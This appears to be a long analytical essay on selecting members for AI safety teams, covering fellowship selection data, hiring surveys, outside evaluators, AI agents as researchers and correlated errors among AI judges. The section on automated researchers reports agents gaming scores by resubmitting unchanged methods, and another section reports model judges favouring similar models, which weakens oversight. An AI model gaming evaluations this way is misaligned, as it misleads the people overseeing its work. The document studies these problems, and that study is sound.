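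Uniform teams also need regular contact with the outside world, including some test that they can fail. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan interviewed ten people connected with small groups in or near the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Among the many small research groups at one organisation, Leverage Research, those that worked on practical goals, such as a cryptocurrency, tended to function better than those that spent ten hours at a time examining their members' minds. This evidence is only suggestive, because Brennan belongs to the community and relies on a few interviews.

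Pace doubted that teams should differ in everything. He compared the field to a start-up accelerator, a programme that supports many young companies. Suppose each company has to get 20 things right, of which ten are general skills, such as hiring and interviewing users, and ten concern its own product. The accelerator wants all its companies to share the general skills but vary in the things that concern their products.

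This works well if the common part is sound. But if ten common assumptions each have an independent 95% chance of being right, and a mistake in any of them is fatal, the field has at most a 60% chance of success, no matter how many teams it has.

The proposal fails when all the teams recruit through the same filter. They might hire from one training course, rely on the same few referees or depend on a funder who prefers a certain kind of person. Their projects may look different, yet everyone they recruit may share an assumption that nobody examines. The process that Trammell described, in which people who reject an argument leave before hearing the rest, could have this effect across a whole field.

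Suppose each team has a 20% chance of finding a good solution. If the teams recruit independently, they also succeed or fail independently. If they all use the same filter to choose members, they share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being right. When it is right, each team independently has a 40% chance of success, and when it is wrong, they all fail. The table shows the chance that at least one team succeeds.

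| Number of teams | Independent recruitment | Same filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

If a funder supports five teams that choose members with the same filter, adding five more such teams raises the chance of success from 46% to 50%. Adding just one team that recruits independently raises it to 57%, even though that team is no more likely to succeed than any of the others. To find people for an independent team, the funder could look at applicants whom several teams have rejected. If the teams rejected able applicants for doubting the same assumption, those applicants may be the best people to fund next.

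## How AI safety teams choose members

AI safety teams try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Others test systems for dangerous abilities or advise governments. Their work differs from a flood panel's in four ways that affect whom they should admit.

The results of AI safety research are hard to check. A researcher with a plan for controlling AI systems far more capable than today's may wait years to find out whether it works, whereas a flood-forecasting panel learns whose forecast was closest after a flood. A team can test how well applicants write code, but it has no equally good test of whether they choose the right problems. This makes rankings by ability less reliable, so the team gains more from watching applicants at work. Recruiters may also be tempted to treat agreement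 with their own views as a sign of ability.

A few approaches to AI safety may turn out to matter far more than all the others. Since nobody yet knows which ones, the field needs people who will try different approaches, even if most of the approaches fail. This favours diversity across the field, though not necessarily within each team.

The whole field may also share a mistaken assumption, for example about which kinds of AI system will be dangerous. More capable recruits who hold the same assumption won't correct it, so people who came to the subject in a different way are more valuable than their test scores indicate.

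Finally, teams have to keep some knowledge secret. A team that finds a way to make an AI system help with a weapon can't publish the method and invite criticism. It needs members who share its goal of preventing harm and will keep the secret. Secrecy also makes it more important to have somebody on the team who doubts its models, because outsiders can't inspect the work and only members can find its mistakes.

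### Selection at MATS

MATS is a large fellowship that places people with experienced AI safety researchers, whom it calls mentors. Its winter 2027 programme has seven tracks, including empirical research, policy and biosecurity. Selection has three stages. Applicants first describe their background, answer written questions and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those on the empirical track then take one or two tests of technical skill and "research taste", or judgement about which research is worth doing. Applicants who get through choose which mentors to apply to. In the last stage, the mentors rank them, often after interviews and work tests, and the final match takes account of both sides' preferences.

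MATS says in its advice to applicants that it selects only about 4–7% of them. It wants people who aim to make AI safe and well governed, rather than those who would be happy with any job in the AI industry. The strongest candidates also have a record of relevant work and credible references.

MATS gives some weight to diversity of research when it chooses mentors. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people offered to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have only 80. Twelve advisers from research organisations, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the offers. MATS generally accepted everyone rated 7 out of 10 or higher, then added some people rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research.

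MATS deliberately gave up some rated ability to get mentors who differed from the rest, and it had a good reason. It suspected that its advisers might share biases, so an unusual researcher's low rating might partly reflect how unusual she was. On neglected subjects, MATS also paid special attention to advisers who specialised in them. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of what the mentors rated 5 to 7 and their fellows later achieved, so it is unclear how much the choice helped or hurt.

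MATS reports that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Its co-director Ryan Kidd earlier gave a figure of 80% for those who took part before 2025, and said that 10% had founded AI safety organisations or teams. These figures show that the programme supplies many of the field's staff, but not how good their work is or how many would have entered the field anyway, since MATS chooses people who already want to. Comparing participants with applicants who only just missed a place would reveal much more.

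### Do selection scores predict good work?

An unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026), posted outside the programme's website, gives much more detail. Software seems to have written much of it, and some of its remarks contradict its own tables, so its figures are less trustworthy than those MATS has published. According to the analysis, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, an AI language model graded their materials, about 600 reached the final stage, and about 120 received offers.

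The analysis compares what MATS knew about applicants with whether they were selected and how highly mentors later rated those who took part.

| Information about the applicant | Relation to selection | Relation to mentors' later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Coding test score | Higher scorers were more likely to get in | Almost none in three cohorts |
| Agreement with a reference ranking of AI risks | Mentors ranked 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1% of the highest | Not tested |
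| Reference from an AI safety organisation | The most helpful type of reference | Average of 7.65 with one, 7.31 without |

The analysis recommends giving the coding test less weight or dropping it. That may be premature, because mentors rate only the people who were admitted, and those admitted with weak test scores usually have other strengths. Suppose nine applicants have every combination of scores from 1 to 3 in coding and in research judgement, and the quality of their work is the sum of the two. Across all nine, the correlation between coding and quality is 0.71. If the programme admits only the three whose scores add up to at least 5, the correlation among them is 0.50. A real programme selects far more strictly, so the test could be useful even though it doesn't predict ratings among fellows.

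*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines several pieces of information about each applicant to predict mentors' ratings. Together they account for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. The last two figures are probably too high because the samples are small. With seven or more predictors and only 55 to 67 fellows, even random numbers would account for more than a tenth of the variation. But excluding rejected applicants lowers the figures, so the true figure for the whole applicant pool could be higher or lower.

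Weak predictions can still be useful when there are many applicants. If a score had a correlation of 0.3 with later performance across the whole pool, the applicants with the top 5.4% of scores would on average perform about 0.6 standard deviations better than the average applicant. With a correlation of 0.5, they would perform one standard deviation better. MATS therefore has good reason to screen its applicants, though small differences between the top scores are weak evidence of who will perform better.

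The ratings are a limited measure of ability. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". According to *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. Some fellows may really be better at everything, but mentors may also partly base all four scores on one overall impression. A mentor who likes a fellow's opinions could then rate her research more highly. MATS decides who receives funding for another 6 to 12 months using both the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of each fellow's work, which should reduce this problem.

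Asking applicants to rank AI risks raises a more serious concern. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a score for how closely an applicant's ordering of risks matched a reference ordering, and recommends keeping the question as an easy and effective screen. But the evidence shows only that mentors tend to choose people with high scores. Mentors who agree with the reference ordering would probably do this whether or not the ordering is correct. A very low score might show that an applicant hasn't thought about the subject, but a programme that prefers the closest matches selects for agreement on conclusions. MATS could instead ask applicants to defend their ordering, and give credit for a good defence of an unusual one.

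References from inside the field have a similar drawback. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that they did not help predict mentors' ratings after accounting for reviewers' scores. Fellows with a referee from an academic science outside AI had the highest average rating, 7.90. There were only nine of these fellows, too few to conclude that outsiders do better, but the result does not support the idea that a good researcher needs a referee from the field.

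### What employers look for

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, research organisations, think tanks and government bodies. Many technical organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they wanted people who could already work with little help. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. They learned little from ordinary academic references, because professors tend to describe all their students as brilliant.

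Relying on referees is sensible because ability is hard to score, and a colleague who has watched somebody for six months knows more than an interviewer does. But people mostly work with others who have similar interests and training. If every organisation relies on the same few referees, each organisation may choose well while the field becomes more uniform.

Some interviewees said that even three-month projects were too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could try out four or five times as many people. A month is long enough to notice that someone writes poor code or makes colleagues' work harder, but not to learn whether they can set their own direction.

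The large AI companies recruit researchers to try out new safety ideas and engineers to build the successful ones into products without making the products worse at other tasks. They fill many of the engineering jobs with existing employees, who know the companies' systems. Outsiders have a better chance at research jobs if they have a particular skill, such as testing language models, or strong "mission alignment". So a company's safety engineers, however able, may share the assumptions of the colleagues whose products they are supposed to make safe.

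Employers hiring for policy work most wanted people with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know how agencies make rules or how Congress differs from the executive branch. A researcher on such a team may add more by knowing whom to contact than by knowing more about AI. This finding is less certain than the others, because fewer of the interviews concerned policy.

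The organisations currently prefer researchers who can quickly run experiments in an established line of research. Most of the technical organisations expected researchers who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experiments. It is hard to know how much to trust this forecast, because MATS had not formally checked how accurate its 2024 study of employers' needs had proved.

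### Refine and the search for new approaches

In 2022 the AI company Conjecture tried to recruit resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking to its incubator, Refine. It hoped that each would develop a research programme radically different from the existing ones. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* argued that newcomers were wrong to think they needed to master mathematics and philosophy or have a background in machine learning. It also noted that those who started alone got almost no feedback.

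Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five participants met the target. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more first. All five said they would highly recommend the programme.

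Refine's organiser mainly attributed its lack of diversity to not trying hard enough to achieve it. He had advertised on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were already alike in many ways when Refine tried to select for diversity, and there was no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist among them. PIBBSS, a programme that did assemble a more varied group, also had trouble attracting social scientists.

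The result is weak evidence about whether unusual people can produce new approaches. If each participant had a 10% chance of success, all five would fail 59% of the time. With a 30% chance each, they would all still fail 17% of the time. A 10% success rate could be excellent if one new approach were worth more than all the others combined, but at that rate a programme would need about 22 participants for a 90% chance of at least one success.

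Conjecture ended Refine, which trained people to find new directions in alignment research, after one cohort. The organiser had come to doubt this aim because it left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to somebody else. AFFINE, a later residential seminar, also tried to help people find new ways of seeing the problem. Its organisers published their account a month after the first seminar, too soon to show whether it led to lasting research.

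### What alignment researchers thought in 2024

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Most were male, most were under 30, and 18% were leading or helping to lead an organisation. About 55% called themselves politically progressive, and only four called themselves conservative. On standard personality scales, they scored higher than the general population in neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion.

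Respondents generally did not think that research was on track to solve the alignment problem, or that existing work covered the plausible approaches well. More than 55% agreed that the field should be more multidisciplinary, although they expected their colleagues to be less keen. They were still most enthusiastic about two popular areas, testing AI systems and interpretability (the study of what happens inside them), and least enthusiastic about theoretical work.

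These views are compatible, because each researcher may sensibly choose the most promising area and the field can still end up with too few people in the others. Recruiters who each hire for the area they find most promising will therefore not fill the gaps. MATS found a similar pattern in its interviews the following year. Employers wanted people for established lines of work, though MATS thought the field might gain more from people who start new ones.

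Respondents also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much they valued hard work, collaboration and people skills. If the members of a selection committee each put intelligence first because they think the others want it, they could make choices that none of them would make alone. Members can avoid this by writing down the qualities they want before they discuss candidates.

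Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of the survey's respondents through LessWrong, a website popular with rationalists, so the sample probably overstates how much the field's members have in common. Their employer, AE Studio, favours neglected approaches, which may have influenced how they interpreted the dissatisfaction they found. More recent evidence is also thin. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of the published material, found that in many cases the only sources were outdated or unreliable.

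### How far should staff agree?

Employers disagree about how much new staff should share their goals and strategy. They disagree most about generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and operations managers. Topaz (2026) argues in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* that the field has too few generalists. She says they need to understand the field well and share its mission because their work involves strategic trade-offs, and that this makes it hard to hire people from ordinary professions without special training. Similarly, the operations manager in Pace's dialogue had to know what a workshop was for.

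Promotion is another reason to consider whether candidates share the organisation's goals. An accountant may never have to make a strategic decision, but a good programme manager could be running the organisation in three years. If she doesn't share its goals, the organisation must either limit how far she is promoted or risk a change of direction.

A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* instead calls the strong preference for insiders tribalism, typical of young communities and a sign that they take little interest in outside views. The commenter adds that the field has few standard working practices of its own and makes no visible effort to learn from research teams in established industries. On this view, the insiders' shared background contributes to their organisational problems.

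Whether a team should hire an outsider depends largely on how quickly she can learn what she needs to know. Suppose an experienced manager from another industry works half as well as an insider for her first six months and 20% better after that. She falls three months' work behind while she learns and needs another 15 months to catch up, so her total output overtakes the insider's after 21 months. If good training cuts the learning period to three months, this happens after ten and a half. An organisation that expects its most important decisions within a year will prefer the insider, while one with a longer view should hire and train the outsider. Topaz also favours training, and describes a new residency programme that prepares generalists for the field.

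A similar disagreement about researchers took place at Forethought, an organisation that studies how society should prepare for very advanced AI. One of its researchers thought that much of its work relied on a narrow set of views about how AI will develop, partly because people deferred to the same few thinkers. She wanted her colleagues' views to be less correlated. She also worried that people who adopt others' conclusions may not notice that they reject some of the assumptions behind those conclusions.

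Another participant mostly agreed but thought that hiring people with completely different basic assumptions would be frustrating and unproductive. He preferred to invite them for about a week to find out exactly where they disagreed. For permanent staff, he wanted people who share a few premises, such as that AI far beyond human ability is possible and may arrive this century, but who disagree about when it will come and what the dangers are. A third participant's shortlist of exciting candidates included someone who did not believe that AI would cause explosive growth. This participant especially wanted people who would achieve more with the team than they and the team would achieve separately, a criterion close to the contribution view.

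Nobody in this discussion wanted colleagues who were indifferent to the organisation's purpose or who already agreed about everything. The participants disagreed about shared models. A week's visit is a good way to discover an unfamiliar objection, but the visitor won't be there six months later when a project tacitly relies on the assumption she questioned. An organisation with ten researchers can probably accommodate one or two who reject some of its basic premises, provided they want to change their colleagues' minds and are willing to change their own.

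Both sides rely on experience and general arguments about groups, and neither has data on outcomes. Nobody appears to have compared AI safety organisations that hired insiders with similar ones that hired outsiders, or followed applicants rejected for not sharing an employer's strategy.

### Evaluators from outside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. These evaluators would be unusual members of a safety team, because the main reason to admit them is their independence. They could see confidential systems and results that outside critics cannot, and the company would have less influence over their pay and promotion than over those of its employees.

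Suppose a company's safety team finds 80% of the serious faults in its models. A new employee might also find 80% by herself, but only 30% of the faults the team misses, because she uses the same methods. With her help, 14% of all the faults would remain. An outside evaluator who finds only 60% of all the faults, but also 60% of the faults the team misses, would leave 8%.

This gain depends on how the evaluator thinks as well as on who employs her. An evaluator who is independent of a company's management can still miss many of the same faults as its safety team, for example because she learned the same methods in the same fellowship. If she finds only 20% of the faults the team misses, 16% will remain, and the company would have done better to hire the employee. Organizations that employ evaluators should therefore recruit some people from fields such as accident investigation or financial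 auditing, as well as from AI safety.

A company that can choose its own evaluators may pick people who are unlikely to object. Evaluators who can only advise may hide results that favour the company's position, like the adviser in Che and Kartik's model. Requiring them to record every test before running it would make results harder to hide. The proposal is so recent that there is no evidence yet of how well such evaluators work.

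### One place on an evaluation team

Suppose a team of three tests AI models for hidden faults and wants a fourth member. It has four finalists. The first is a security engineer with the best record. The second investigated air accidents for ten years and has since learned to test AI models. The third is a former fellow who trained with two of the team's members and shares the team's goals and its view of how AI systems go wrong. The fourth is a research manager whose previous teams all spoke highly of her.

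The team gives each candidate a model with 20 planted faults. The team's three current members have already found 12 of these between them. Each candidate first works on the model alone, then spends a day working on it with the team.

| Candidate | Faults found alone | Of these, new to the team | Further faults colleagues find with her help | Team's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | 14 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
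| Accident investigator | 8 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Former fellow | 12 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Research manager | 7 | 1 | 3 | 16 |

On the ability view, the best choice is the engineer, who found the most faults alone. On the diversity view, it is the investigator, who found the most faults that the team had missed. On the agreement view, it is the former fellow, because she can start at once and her colleagues already trust her with confidential results. On the contribution view, it is the research manager, whose presence helped the others find three more faults.

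The investigator also gives the team the highest total, but the lead over the engineer could easily be luck because the test is so short. If two candidates each had a 50% chance of finding any given fault that the team had missed, their results would still differ by two or more out of eight about 45% of the time.

The investigator may also need more help than the test showed. If a colleague had to spend a day a week running experiments for her, and the team therefore found two fewer faults, its total would fall to 15, the same as with the engineer. A break-even calculation should include the effect of such help on the team's total, as well as the candidates' errors.

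The team should first check that all four want to prevent harm, would report an unwelcome result and can keep a secret. It does not need to ask whether they agree about when dangerous AI will arrive. It could then pay the engineer, the investigator and the research manager for a four-week trial on new models with planted faults, which would not expose confidential results. People outside the team should plant the faults, because team members would tend to plant the kinds they already know how to find.

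If the investigator keeps finding faults that the others miss, the team should hire her even though the engineer finds more faults when working alone. If she stops finding such faults, the engineer is the better choice if the team needs technical skill more than coordination, and otherwise the research manager is. The former fellow would be the best choice only if urgent confidential work left no time for a trial.

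## AI systems as members of a safety team

AI safety teams now give some of their research and reviewing to AI agents, which are language models that can write programs, run experiments and work on a task for hours or days. These teams therefore have to choose among models as well as people. They need to know how well a model works alone and whether its mistakes differ from those of the other members.

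### Agents as researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten known failures of AI models, including deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false beliefs). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods, trying them on a small model and scoring the results on public tests. On all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the small model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

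For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach this result.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The agents, unlike the people, could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a typical chance error of 2 points, the best of 150 would look about 5 points better than it really was, compared with about 2 points for the best of four human ideas. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and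 people refine what the agents find.

The agents did well without much variety. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the small model on better answers that it had written itself. Starting five agents from five different human ideas did not help, perhaps because every method soon got a score and agents could quickly drop a poor one. Variety could still matter where good results are harder to recognise. When the researchers accepted only novel methods for two of the failures, the winning method did much better than the usual one in a separate audit of power seeking, but worse in an audit of sycophancy.

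The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In two thirds of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A team should watch for cheating by agents, just as it should check that a human candidate shares its goals.

Agents have done much worse on research that no automatic test can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 and extra computing for experiments. They did all the engineering, but the original authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

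The agents had started with ideas close to the authors' own, then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. A separate reviewing agent never recommended accepting either paper and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mainly responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the research. A critic adds little to a team if the members doing the work don't act on the criticism.

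This evidence comes from only two papers, and the authors who graded them knew that AI had written them. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, nearly all the failures recurred. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to check. AI agents' work could therefore contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a team could become confident in a false result. Having a second model check the work will help only if that model doesn't make the same errors.

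### When models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

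More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the researchers' regression for the first set of questions, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 14 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. In the second set, coming from the same company added about 7 points, and higher accuracy added about 5.

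Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this pattern, because two good models that both give the true answer would both be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked this for 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. Removing the questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

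Shared mistakes also make models biased judges of one another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the similarity of two models as:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

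Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% correct, compared with 41%). A team that has one model check a similar model's work may therefore overrate that work.

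### The effective number of judges

A group of n judges whose errors have a correlation of r is worth n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent judges. If r = 0.8 for copies of a model, ten copies are worth about 1.2 independent judges, and no number of copies would be worth more than 1.25.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. On the main set of questions, their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A unanimous verdict from nine models that a system is safe could therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems.

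Other researchers have since found similarly low numbers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) studied 32 models on similar questions. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges, each a model paired with a set of instructions, checked product information for online shops.

| Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
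| 32 models (Li and colleagues) | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 |
| 15 small models (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.60–0.83 | 1.2–1.6 |

The formula gives the correlations for Li and colleagues and the effective numbers for the small models. The range for the small models is wide because a few questions with extreme answers raise the usual measure of correlation.

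Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same kind of question. This comparison favours people, because the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. An error that most of them shared would not have counted as an error.

The formula strictly applies to averages. For majority votes, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the error rate that remains with an unlimited number of models, a result it credits to the work behind *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026):

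remaining error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

Here α is each model's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model is right. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong 17% of the time when ρ = 0.8 and 9% of the time when ρ = 0.4.

A team may do better with its best model alone than with a panel of models. In Kohli's tests, the best model did about as well as the panel on one set of questions and clearly better on the others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is little evidence of knowledge that the vote missed, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers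 would be right about 99% of the time. Many different answers are useful mainly when the team can check which one is right, as it can when agents write a program that must pass a test.

### Making the judges differ

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because a model's maker, like a person's nationality, predicts errors only loosely. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At those correlations, five models from one family would be worth 1.6 independent judges, and five from different families would be worth 2.1. But Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most highly correlated pairs in his panel came from different companies. Among the 15 small models, there was no clear difference.

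Giving copies of one model different instructions seems to help even less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that assigning each copy a different reasoning strategy did not improve majority votes on competition mathematics, and that choosing a more capable model mattered much more. In Kohli's panel, asking models to reason step by step raised their error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) gave agents invented ages, sexes, ethnicities and occupations. This lowered accuracy by an average of 1.35 percentage points in teams whose members had an equal say, and by 0.3 points in teams with a leader. However, equal teams got better at detecting implicit hate speech, and teams with a leader got better at answering questions about social situations. The agents were small models playing demographic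 roles, so the experiment is weak evidence about teams whose models differ in knowledge or methods.

Testing combinations of models is more promising. Li and colleagues tested every possible panel of five or seven of their 32 models on four sets of questions. In all eight cases, some other panel was both more accurate and more varied than the panel of the most accurate models. Replacing one or two of the top six models with models ranked between 15th and 32nd was enough to improve both. The gain in accuracy was only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and some of it could be luck, because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same questions.

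Rewards for individual accuracy can also reduce variety. In the mathematical model in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (Wang, Su and Plotkin, 2026), such rewards lead members to copy one another until they all rely on the same information.

### Adding a copy, another model or a person

Suppose a team averages the risk estimates of ten copies of a model, and the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another. The team wants to add an eleventh judge. The table shows how many independent judges the enlarged panel would be worth if all the judges were equally accurate.

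| Eleventh judge | Error correlation with the copies | One vote each | Copies share one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| A different model | 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| A person | 0.3 | 1.36 | 1.65 |
| A person with unrelated errors | 0 | 1.46 | 2.20 |

If a safety team consists of ten copies of an AI system, an eleventh copy adds almost nothing. A person adds more, but most of her value is lost if she has only one vote in eleven. Letting the copies share one vote recovers much of that value.

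The size of her vote should also depend on her accuracy. If her errors are unrelated to the copies' errors and she has one vote in eleven, she is more useful than another copy as long as her errors are less than about four times as large as a copy's. If she has half the vote, that limit falls to about 1.6 times.

More copies of a model are a poor substitute for a person on this panel, even though a person costs more. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. For the price of one person's hour, the team could run 37 more copies for an hour, but they would raise the panel's worth only from 1.22 to 1.24. If a person reads the models' verdicts before reviewing the work, her errors may come to resemble theirs, so the team should ask her to record her own verdict first.

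These correlations come from questions with known answers, and they could be higher or lower in safety research. A team can measure them on its own work by planting faults in a model or a piece of research, as it might when testing human candidates. If its current models find 12 of 20 faults, the team should judge a new model mainly by how many of the other eight it finds. A model that finds 13 faults, including one of those eight, adds less than one that finds only six, including three of the eight.
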